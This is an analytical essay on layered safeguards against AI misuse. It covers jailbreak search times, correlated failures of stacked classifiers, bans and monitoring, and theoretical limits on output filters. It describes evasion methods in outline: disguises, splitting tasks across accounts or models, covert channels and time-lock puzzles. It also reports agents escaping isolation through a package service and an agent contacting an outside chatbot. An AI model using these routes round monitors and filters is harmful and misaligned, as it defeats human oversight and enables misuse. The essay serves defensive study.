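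The factor of 40 is less precise than it looks, because it compares only two successful searches. If jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate per hour of searching, a single discovery after seven hours would be consistent with an average search time of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The change from exploiting a public weakness to inventing a new attack is probably better evidence of progress than the ratio.

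The progress was also uneven. The UK AI Security Institute often found the same model much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological misuse, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's red-team lead, the time needed to jailbreak the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes for some developers to about five hours for others. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into safeguards. In data from a public competition, a model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that the weaker classifier guarding it doesn't.

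The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the institute's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Another system, which the newspaper didn't name, gave instructions for a lethal mixture after a program had sent it thousands of prompts. The six-hour figure isn't directly comparable to the seven hours from 2025, because hacking and biological misuse have different safeguards and the attackers' tools have improved.

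### Is a higher cost a form of protection?

The institute's record and the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found for Anthropic's cascade support the pessimistic claim that every classifier has failed when tested hard enough. But no result could refute that claim, because if a classifier holds up, a pessimist can always say the test wasn't hard enough. The claim also doesn't distinguish a weakness that takes 10 minutes to find from one that takes weeks.

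A safeguard arguably succeeds if it makes misuse too slow or expensive for most of the people who might attempt it. The extra hours matter most for people without much skill. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak, and someone who needs a chatbot's help to make a weapon may well be a novice at jailbreaking too. But attackers can automate or buy some of that skill. A price of $14,000 would stop most individuals but not a criminal group that expects to earn more from the attack.

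Other people can also use a jailbreak without repeating the search for it. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and 100 people use it before the developer repairs the weakness, the search took about four minutes per user. If people take up the jailbreak at a steady rate, halving the time before the repair could protect as much as doubling the time needed for the search. A developer can shorten the time before the repair only for a model it hosts.

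The drop in answer quality that jailbreaks can cause is a less dependable form of protection. Anthropic's researchers found that some disguises cause the model to lose much of its scientific ability. But the institute says its universal jailbreaks extracted information almost as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give, and Penligent reports that the universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. A skilled attacker may therefore avoid the degraded answers that an amateur may have to accept.

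Attackers can also switch models. Someone facing a $14,000 search on Claude Fable 5 can spend $58 on Grok 4.5 instead, if Grok is good enough for their purpose.

The institute takes this into account in its argument for safeguards. It expects dangerous capabilities to become cheaper to reproduce, so that they will eventually be available in some model without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay this, giving governments and companies time to prepare, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer". In December 2025, it estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, even a perfect classifier on the leading model would keep a new capability out of general reach for less than a year.

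## Do several layers multiply the protection?

A determined attacker can often get past one classifier, so developers use several safeguards together. A harmful request may have to get past an input check, the model's own refusal and an output check. If each layer lets through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, all three together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks, perhaps those using one unusual disguise, defeat all three layers. Each layer still lets through 10% overall, so testing each one separately would give the same results. But about 5% of attacks succeed, fifty times as many as before. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would barely help, and an attacker who discovers the disguise can use it every time.

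Most real cases probably fall somewhere between these two. If two layers each miss a share *p* of attacks, the share that both miss is

*p*² + φ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here φ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same attacks.

| Correlation φ | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
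| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the layers' failures nearly doubles the number of successful attacks on the weaker pair of layers and multiplies it by eleven for the stronger pair. Correlated failures therefore matter more when the individual layers are better.

A tester can avoid assuming independence by measuring each layer on the attacks that got past the earlier ones. When Sharma and colleagues replayed red-teamers' prompts, the success rate fell from 14% without classifiers to 2% with the request classifier and 0.5% with both. The request classifier therefore let through about one in seven of the attacks that worked on the model, and the answer classifier let through a quarter of those. The answer classifier would probably have missed a smaller share of an ordinary sample of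 harmful answers, because the ones it missed here came from attacks that had already got past two other safeguards. Multiplying by that smaller share would have overstated the combined protection.

### False rejects add up

If any layer can block an answer, a harmless answer has to pass all of them. Three layers that each block 1% of harmless answers block almost 3% together if their mistakes are independent. If they all block the same harmless answers, the total stays at 1%. Similar layers therefore block fewer harmless answers than diverse ones, but they add less protection.

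John Daugman, who developed the most widely used method of iris recognition, examined this problem in a short note, *Combining Multiple Biometrics*. Suppose a strong test rejects 1 in 1,000 genuine users and accepts 1 in 1,000 impostors, while a weak test makes each of these errors 1 time in 100. The table shows how many errors to expect among 100,000 genuine users and 100,000 impostors if the tests fail independently.

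| Rule | False accepts | False rejects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Both tests must accept | 1 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| Either test may accept | 1,099 | 1 | 1,100 |

Adding the weak test makes the total number of errors 5.5 times as high under either rule, even though the test provides information. A bank might still prefer the second row if it considers a false accept more than about ten times as bad as a false reject, since that row has 99 fewer false accepts and 999 more false rejects. But it should first check whether raising the strong test's threshold would prevent as many false accepts with fewer false rejects.

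The harm comes from letting the weak test overrule the strong one. If both tests return calibrated log-likelihood ratios and their evidence is independent, the bank can add the two ratios and compare the sum with a single threshold. The weak test then changes the decision only in close cases, and the bank's expected cost can't rise. But if the tests rely on the same evidence, the sum counts it twice. Two copies of one detector that each return 2.3, a likelihood ratio of ten to one, would add up to 4.6, or a hundred to one. Developers can correct for this by learning a weight for each detector from labelled cases with logistic regression, but the weights may not suit an attack unlike those cases.

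In a cascade, the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the first one flagged, and it can clear them. This reduces false rejects but adds false accepts. If the first classifier misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the second wrongly clears 4% of the rest, the cascade misses about 5%.

### How speech researchers judge two systems in series

A voice login that resists forgery pairs a countermeasure with a speaker verifier. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, describe three ways to connect them: countermeasure first, verifier first, or both at once. The caller gets in only if both accept, so the order affects computing time but not the decision.

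The countermeasure's error rate is a poor guide to how well this combination works. Kinnunen and colleagues give the example of a forgery that sounds natural but nothing like the customer. The countermeasure may well miss it, but a good verifier will reject it, so the miss does little harm. Missing a clone that nearly always fools the verifier does far more harm. The countermeasure's equal error rate gives both misses the same weight.

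The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) instead measures the average cost of the mistakes that the two systems make together. In their 2020 paper, Kinnunen and colleagues simplify it for a developer who can adjust the countermeasure but not the verifier:

t-DCF = C₀ + C₁ × (countermeasure's false-reject rate) + C₂ × (countermeasure's false-accept rate)

C₀ is the cost of the verifier's own mistakes, which would remain even with a perfect countermeasure. It is the same for every countermeasure, so comparing two of them requires only the other terms. C₁ is mainly the cost of turning away customers whom the verifier would have accepted, with a small deduction for ordinary impostors whom the countermeasure happens to stop. C₂ depends on how well forgeries work against the verifier:

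C₂ = (share of forgeries) × (cost of accepting one) × (share of forgeries the verifier would accept)

The table applies the formula to a bank where 5% of calls are forgeries, accepting a fraudster is ten times as bad as rejecting a customer, and 1% of the genuine recordings come from ordinary impostors. The verifier has a 2% error rate on genuine speech, and the countermeasure has a 5% rate for each kind of error.

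| Forgeries the verifier would accept | C₁ | C₂ | Cost without countermeasure | Cost with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.471 | 0.089 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.221 | 0.077 |
| 2% | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.067 |

The countermeasure is the same in every row. Against good clones it cuts the cost to a fifth, but against forgeries that the verifier already rejects, it more than doubles the cost because it turns away real customers. A countermeasure also helps less when attacks are rare. When Kinnunen and colleagues assumed one forgery in 1,000 attempts, even a strong entry from the 2019 challenge was only slightly better than no countermeasure.

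Kinnunen and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer has to set the countermeasure's threshold on development data. For synthesised and converted speech, the leading system's error score rose from 0.037 to 0.326, on a scale where 1 means the countermeasure is useless. For replayed speech, the leading system's score hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the synthesised and converted forgeries were more varied, so the development data represented the test data less well. Two systems also require two thresholds, and at the time the researchers had no formula for the best pair.

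Speech researchers later developed two other measures for complete systems. One, the tandem equal error rate (t-EER), extends the ordinary EER to a system with two thresholds. It is measured at the pair of thresholds where the combined system rejects customers, accepts ordinary impostors and accepts forgeries at the same rate. Like the ordinary EER, it requires no assumptions about costs or how common attacks are, so a particular bank can't use it to choose a threshold.

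The architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF) treats the whole system as one detector with one score and one threshold. It adds up the penalties for rejecting customers, accepting impostors and accepting forgeries, weighting each by how common that kind of caller is. ASVspoof 5 used it for complete verification systems because it works whether a team connected two detectors or built a single network for both tasks.

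FAR.AI's leaderboard similarly tests each language model product as a whole. Customers care about what gets through in the end, so this is more useful to them than separate results for each layer. A developer deciding whether to improve the classifier or the model also needs a metric like the t-DCF, which shows what each part contributes.

### The same formula for a model that refuses

We can adapt the t-DCF to a language model with an output classifier behind it. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful requests that the model would answer, and *o* the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Let C_block be the cost of withholding a harmless answer and C_harm the cost of releasing a harmful one. The average cost per request is

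cost = C₀ + C₁ × (classifier's false-reject rate) + C₂ × (classifier's false-accept rate)

C₀ = (1 − *h*) × *o* × C_block

C₁ = (1 − *h*) × (1 − *o*) × C_block

C₂ = *h* × *m* × C_harm

C₀ covers the model's own unnecessary refusals, which the classifier can't undo. The classifier is worth having if the harm it prevents, C₂ × (1 − false-accept rate), is greater than the harm it causes, C₁ × (false-reject rate).

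Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a harmful answer is 10,000 times as bad as a blocked harmless one, and the model never refuses harmless requests. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless answers and misses 5% of harmful ones. The harm totals below are for a million requests, in units of one blocked harmless answer.

| Harmful requests the model would answer | Cost without classifier | Cost with classifier |
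|---|---|---|
| 14% | 14,000 | about 1,200 |
| 1% | 1,000 | about 550 |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 505 |

The classifier is worthwhile only if the model would answer more than about 0.5% of harmful requests. If a harmful answer is 1,000,000 times as bad, that threshold falls to about 0.005%, and almost any model would need one.

A developer could easily underestimate *m* by measuring it on plain requests, which a well-trained model nearly always refuses. For someone with a working jailbreak, *m* may be close to 100%. The developer also has to measure the classifier's false-accept rate on harmful answers that this model gives under attack, because those are the only harmful answers that reach the classifier. A rate measured on harmful text from a model without safety training could be far too low if the jailbreaks that work on this model also produce answers that are hard to recognise.

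### Do the layers fail together?

The t-DCF assumes that the countermeasure and the verifier fail independently. Kinnunen and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that the two systems perform different tasks, train on different speakers, usually measure different features of the sound, and may come from different companies. But they acknowledge that the assumption is restrictive, and say they made it mainly so that separate teams could measure each system's error rates on different data. They suggest checking how much the dependence matters if both systems' scores are available for the same recordings.

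Most of those reasons don't apply to a language model and its classifier. Both have to recognise the same kind of harm, usually in the same text, and one company often trains both to follow similar rules. Anthropic made its first classifiers by retraining Claude models. This shared background is a good reason not to assume by default that the layers fail independently, though it doesn't prove that they fail on the same attacks.

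Speech countermeasures have also become more alike. Early ones used many different hand-designed measurements of sound, while the leading entries in ASVspoof 5's open condition relied on large pretrained speech models. Team T45 won that condition by combining the scores of several models with different architectures. Combining scores can average out mistakes that the models make separately, but it can't recover a trace of forgery that none of them detects. When the organisers tested four leading systems on other collections, all four did worse. This suggests shared weaknesses, although it isn't clear from their separate error rates whether the systems missed the same recordings.

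Layers can also have opposite weaknesses, which protects better than if they failed independently. In Xin and colleagues' tests, GradSafe missed 3% of plain requests and all the disguised ones, while InjecGuard missed 53% of plain requests and none of the disguised ones. If half of all attacks were plain and half were disguised, GradSafe would miss about 52% and InjecGuard about 27%. Multiplying these rates predicts that 14% would get past both, but the true figure would be at most 1.5%, because InjecGuard catches all the disguised requests and GradSafe misses only 3% of the plain ones. Together they would flag between 12% and 18% of harmless requests. The calculation covers just one disguise, and another might get past both filters.

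Stacking layers helps little against an attack that gets past each one most of the time. In Wang, Ji and colleagues' test, the multi-turn attack succeeded at least 64% of the time against every safeguard, so it would get past any two of them together at least 41% of the time even if they failed independently.

The best evidence that developers can reduce dependence between layers comes from Anthropic's probe, which shared fewer mistakes with a separate classifier than two ordinary classifiers shared with each other. This may be because a model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer well, so its activations, which the probe reads, may reveal a meaning that isn't obvious in the text. But if an attacker misleads the model about what it is helping with, the model may fail to refuse and the probe may fail to detect the request.

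Layers are also more independent when some of them don't read the conversation. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, groups current practice into five interventions: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model further afterwards, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and evaluating the model before release. A phrase that fools a classifier doesn't give the model knowledge it never acquired or get an unverified user into a restricted programme. However, a model with web access may find the missing knowledge online, and an attacker may borrow or steal a verified account.

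Layers may also share infrastructure. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes an example from the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be cut off from one another and from the internet. They got around both restrictions through one internal service for fetching software packages, which they used as a message board and as a route online. These safeguards isolated the agents rather than classifying their output, but two output classifiers that run on the same server or receive the same truncated text could also fail together.

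Repairs can also make the layers' failures dependent. If a developer retrains every layer on the same list of discovered attacks, all of them get better at catching those attacks but may keep the same gaps elsewhere. The developer can check for shared gaps by having every layer score every red-teaming attempt, including those an earlier layer blocked. The developer could then calculate how often the layers miss the same attack and publish these joint miss rates without publishing the attacks.

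### Layers that act over time

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, calls the company's approach "defense in depth". According to 日本時事新聞, the approach has four layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting the files and networks it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring for anything unusual. If one layer fails, OpenAI intends another to prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can intervene.

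OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research, when it can't yet count on the model's training, and on that training, classifiers and later investigation once the model is in public use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. OpenAI has also delayed models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

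After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or attempts to copy the model. 日本時事新聞 notes that these investigations can combine information from several accounts. This helps if an attacker splits a harmful project into innocent-looking parts and requests each from a different account, because a classifier that reads one exchange at a time cannot connect them.

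Investigation can lead to a ban. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations for assessment and says the company can revoke access. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes blocking individual end users of businesses that build on its models, using identifiers the businesses supply. Under the rules for GPT-5, requests with a blocked identifier can no longer reach that model, and a business with repeated violations can lose access altogether.

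Bans change the arithmetic of repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting a harmful answer, and each failed attempt has a chance *q* of getting the account banned before the next one. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being banned is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

The table gives the results if 1% of attempts succeed. In the last column, the attacker opens a new account after each ban, up to ten in all.

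| Chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | certain eventually | certain eventually |
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 17% | 84% |
| 20% | 5% | 39% |

Even a 5% chance of a ban cuts the chance of success with one account to about one in six. Most of that benefit disappears if the attacker can easily open new accounts, which is why OpenAI tells businesses to stop blocked users from doing so. The table also overstates the protection, because an attacker remembers what worked and begins the second account with a better method.

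If the developer reviews accounts once a night, a program can make hundreds of attempts before the first review. Limiting how fast an account can make requests would give the review more time to catch up. NIST's rules for biometric logins similarly require a delay after ten failures.

### Using several flags against one account

Several flags can be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of an attacker's requests and 0.05% of an ordinary user's, and each makes 100 requests. If the developer bans users after one flag, it catches 99% of such attackers but also bans 5% of ordinary users. If it waits for three flags, it still catches 88% of the attackers but bans only about 1 ordinary user in 50,000.

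This calculation assumes that each user's flags are independent, which is wrong for people whose work resembles misuse. If the classifier flags 10% of a chemist's harmless requests, the chemist is almost certain to get at least three flags in 100 requests, and would look worse than the attacker. Banning the chemist would also be a more serious mistake than blocking one answer. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so a false reject at this stage could permanently cut someone off from the model.

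Vetted access is one way to protect such people. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI offers stronger capabilities to approved users through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defence, and Rosalind, its model for the life sciences. The company counts both among its safeguards because they limit attackers' access to those capabilities. An identity check also makes a later ban more effective, since a banned user can get a new email address much more easily than a new identity.

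Reviewing conversations over time requires a record of them, and some business customers don't want a developer to retain theirs, often for good reasons such as medical privacy. The developer can still score each exchange as it happens and keep only the score or a short description of the suspected problem. That may be enough to notice a pattern, but nobody can reread deleted conversations when a flag looks mistaken or a new kind of misuse is discovered.

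### Delay, detection and a record

A later layer's protection depends on how many answers the misuse requires. Suppose an attacker has a reliable jailbreak, and monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting each harmful exchange in time to stop the next one.

| Harmful answers needed | Chance of getting them all unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |

Monitoring this weak would rarely stop someone who needs one answer, but it would interrupt most people who need fifty. This supports Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks, since a novice needs help at many steps. Monitoring offers less protection against a skilled person who lacks only one piece of information, or an attacker who can spread the fifty questions across accounts the developer can't link.

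Layers can therefore slow misuse, raise the chance of discovering it and leave a record for investigators, but they can't guarantee that every harmful answer is blocked. Clifford's overview for policymakers, *Preventing AI Misuse*, similarly concludes that no available method is completely reliable. A report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frontier safeguards as still at an early stage and sets out their known limitations.

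Monitoring can detect a breach quickly and still be too late to contain it, as an incident during training at OpenAI shows. 日本時事新聞 reports that on September 20, 2026, an agent used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and added blocks in two independent layers. Monitoring allowed OpenAI to repair the weakness, but only after the agent had sent the questions.

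## Could any filter on outputs be complete?

Every safeguard described so far misses something, but that leaves open whether a good enough classifier could stop every harmful output. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a similar question, in which a customer gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner.

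The program can still leak data after its files and messages are blocked. It can encode data in the amount of a bill that the owner has to receive, or vary how heavily it uses the computer in a pattern that another program can detect. Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel, because it is meant to carry information, and the computer's workload a covert channel, because it isn't. Cutting the program off from all other programs would solve the problem, but Lampson calls this "quite impractical". An easier approach is to accept some leakage and limit how much a channel can carry. For example, a standard form for bills could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

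A language model's answer is a legitimate channel that can hide far more information than a bill can. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a text can't reliably hide a message with more bits than the text's entropy, a measure of how many ways the model could have written it. A reply chosen from four equally likely ones can hide 2 bits. An essay with 500 free choices between two equally natural words can hide up to 500 bits, or about 60 typed characters.

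A model can leak information unintentionally. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its instructions, its ordinary answers still carry some information about the secret.

Lampson's program works for its owner, but a language model usually has no plan to help the person misusing it. That person has to tell the model what to hide and how, and the defender can read those instructions. Several of the proofs below depend on whether the filter receives these instructions as input.

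### Programs whose behaviour no filter can predict

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that no filter can always tell whether a text has a forbidden meaning. Their first argument, which covers answers containing computer programs, relies on Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

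No filter can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will delete the user's files. Given any program P that deletes nothing, someone could write a longer program that runs P and then deletes the files. The longer program is harmful only if P eventually finishes, so a filter that always classified such programs correctly would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. For example, P might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop when it finds one. Classifying the longer program correctly would then require determining whether the conjecture is true.

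The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which texts break the rules. If no algorithm can, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

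If answers have a maximum length, however, there are only finitely many of them, and a list of all the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect filter. Nobody could write this list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. But because such a list exists in principle, undecidability alone doesn't rule out a perfect filter for a real model.

A filter can also make infinitely many mistakes and still err extremely rarely in practice. For example, it could pass only a finite list of permitted answers that covers nearly everything people ordinarily ask for. Such a filter would never let a forbidden answer through, and Amer and colleagues show that a long enough list makes false rejections as rare as the developer likes. Compiling the list may again be impossible, but the example shows that undecidability doesn't set a minimum error rate.

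A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the rule. No filter can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever delete a file, but a filter can check whether a program does so in its first million steps by running it that long. A monitor that sees each action before it happens doesn't need to predict anything, because it can stop any program that tries to delete a file. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends the impossibility results to checks on AI agents' programs, but finds that exact checks are possible in finite cases.

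Monitoring actions is useful for agents that work on the developer's computers. It doesn't help with an answer about weapons, because delivering the text is the harm, so the monitor has to judge the text before the user reads it. But an expert can often predict whether a recipe would work, so undecidability is more of an obstacle to filtering malware than to filtering chemistry.

### Codes and puzzles

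The second argument in *LLM Censorship* covers answers of limited length. If two people agree that "the train is late" means "sell the shares", nobody else can tell this from the sentence. Glukhov and colleagues reason that if a text is forbidden, its coded version should also be forbidden for anyone who can decode it. But if the filter has no information about which codes the reader knows, any innocent-looking text could be a forbidden one in code, so the filter has to block everything or nothing.

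This proof assumes that the reader might know any code and that the model can apply it without mistakes. The first assumption is very generous to the attacker. Someone with a codebook in which one innocent sentence stands for a whole recipe already has the recipe. To learn anything new, the reader needs a general rule for encoding texts they haven't seen, and normally has to give the model that rule. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover a filter that reads both the request and the answer, and that they didn't consider filters that read a model's internals. The result is a good argument against relying on a classifier that sees only the answer, but it doesn't rule out a complete filter that reads the whole exchange or the model's internals.

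Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result that doesn't require a secret code. They use a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The maker multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, chooses a number *r*, and asks for

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

This is the remainder after squaring *r* a total of *t* times and dividing by *n*. Cryptographers believe that someone who knows only *n* has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The maker knows *p* and *q* and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

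For example, let *p* = 5, *q* = 7, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares ten times. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 24, gets a remainder of 16, and needs only four squarings to compute 2^16. Both get the answer 16. If *n* has 2,048 binary digits and *t* is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings and the maker only a few thousand multiplications.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem is about filters on requests. It shows that an attacker can lock a forbidden request inside a puzzle and hide the puzzle in the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. A model with enough computing time can recover the request and follow it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the prompt from a harmless one, if time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe.

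A second theorem covers output filters, and it holds even for a filter that also reads the request and uses more computing power than the model. Here the model's answer contains the puzzle, and the harm appears only when something outside the system solves it. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that an output filter can fail if it has less computing power than the environment that receives the output. A more familiar example is a business plan that looks reasonable but subtly leads a company to exclude certain customers. The harm emerges only when the company carries out the plan.

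These theorems prove that filters of a certain kind fail for some model, not for every model. The researchers construct that model for the proof, and in the 2025 paper they concede that its behaviour is contrived. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of over $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts. The warning is reasonable, but it is not evidence that models trained in the usual way solve hidden puzzles.

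The output theorem also assumes that the receiver can spend a very long time solving the puzzle. In the proof, this time grows exponentially with the model's own running time, so nobody could unlock weapon instructions this way from a large model. An easier puzzle could still get past a filter with little computing power, but a filter with more could solve it. The theorem is more convincing for outputs whose consequences take a long time to appear.

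Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computing as the model itself. A probe has that access and reuses the model's calculations, so the theorems don't rule out an effective probe that needs little extra computing, though they don't show that one exists either.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that systems with such filters "can never be completely safe". This is fair if "completely" means guaranteed for every possible model. But the proofs don't establish whether anyone could find a hole in a particular classifier, how long it would take or how useful the resulting answer would be.

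### Harmless answers that add up

Another problem is that answers can be harmless individually but reveal a secret together. Suppose a company gives its assistant the destination of a surprise staff trip, one of 64 possible cities, and instructs it not to reveal the city. An employee asks questions such as whether to bring a coat, whether the flight takes more than three hours and whether the hotel is near a beach. If each answer rules out half the remaining cities, six answers identify the destination, even though none names it.

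Another employee might ask the same questions just to pack a suitcase. A detector that evaluates one exchange at a time receives identical text from both employees, so it must give them the same score. The log-likelihood ratio is 0, and better training can't change this because the exchange contains no evidence that distinguishes the two employees.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines direct harm as a single message that achieves a harmful aim by itself. A harmful task that is split up may contain no such message, and the paper adds that nobody can list all harmful aims in advance. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) concludes that detection requires a memory of other exchanges. Monitors like the one in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) have this memory.

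Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to measure how much an asker learns from a set of answers:

leakage = *p*(after) × log [ *p*(after) / *p*(before) ]

Here *p* is the asker's confidence in the correct answer to the forbidden question. Multiplying by the final confidence gives more weight to answers that leave the asker nearly certain. Going from 10% to 90% therefore counts far more than going from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold increases. For the surprise trip, using logarithms to base 2, the leakage builds up like this:

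| Answers received | Confidence in the right city | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 32 | 0.03 bits |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.38 bits |
| 5 | 1 in 2 | 2.5 bits |
| 6 | certain | 6 bits |

To test the idea, the researchers had small language models split multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry into harmless-looking ones and ask them of a larger model protected by Llama Guard 3. This caused more leakage than a standard jailbreaking method and triggered the filter less often, though the difference in leakage was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons. The test measured whether the small model's confidence in the right option increased, which is much easier to achieve than carrying out anything dangerous.

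### The price of a guarantee

A defender could guarantee safety against this kind of questioning by capping how much each answer leaks. If the cap is ε and the answers are suitably independent, *k* answers leak at most *k* × ε. The cap has to hold for the best-informed asker, because someone who has narrowed the trip down to two cities learns a full bit from the next answer, while someone starting from 64 learns only 0.03 bits by this measure.

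Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple way to enforce the cap. The system gives the real answer with probability

*t* = ε / (largest possible leakage from one answer)

and otherwise returns nothing useful. If the company wants to leak at most 0.6 bits over six questions, ε is 0.1 bits and the largest leakage is 1 bit, so the assistant answers one question in ten. The employee who is packing a suitcase also gets one answer in ten. If the company wants the same total to hold over 60 questions, the assistant can answer only one in a hundred.

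The researchers also prove a more general limit for every method that meets the cap. A harmless user can still learn a lot if the subject is far enough from the forbidden one, or if the answers lead a would-be attacker towards harmless conclusions. Under the guarantee, a toxicologist should therefore lose a great deal of useful information, but a poet very little. Data privacy has a similar history. After names were removed from records, people could still identify individuals by combining other details, so researchers developed differential privacy, which limits how much a release can reveal about any one person.

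This trade-off applies to a guarantee against the worst case. To calculate the most a real model could leak, a developer would have to consider every question and everything an asker might already know, which is hardly feasible. A developer who accepts an estimate of the risk instead can let the model answer far more questions, but without that guarantee.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, come closer to putting a cost on an attack. They show that an attacker who wants an error rate of at most δ needs at least

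log(1/δ) / (bits leaked per query)

queries. At 0.01 bits per query and an error rate of 1%, that is about 660 queries. In their experiments, attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when the model also revealed the probabilities behind its words, and a few dozen when it showed its full reasoning. A developer can therefore make an attack slower by showing less, even without a perfect filter. This is similar to Lampson's cheaper solution of limiting a channel's capacity.

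### When the guarded model does only the harmless part

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied tasks split between two models. A strong model with safeguards did the difficult but harmless part, and a weaker model that would accept harmful requests did the rest. On 300 programming tasks that called for a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

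That was the largest gain among the pairs they tested. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus, so the strong model's contribution varied a lot. GPT-4 graded the programs, and a human security expert might have judged some of them differently. Still, the experiment shows that a model can contribute to misuse without producing any harmful output, so even a perfect output classifier on the strong model would have had nothing to block.

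Harmless answers can also be used to make another model better at harmful tasks. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

### Models that anyone can download

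An output classifier protects a service, not the model behind it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that control mechanisms can't restrict the inputs and outputs of a model that users run themselves.

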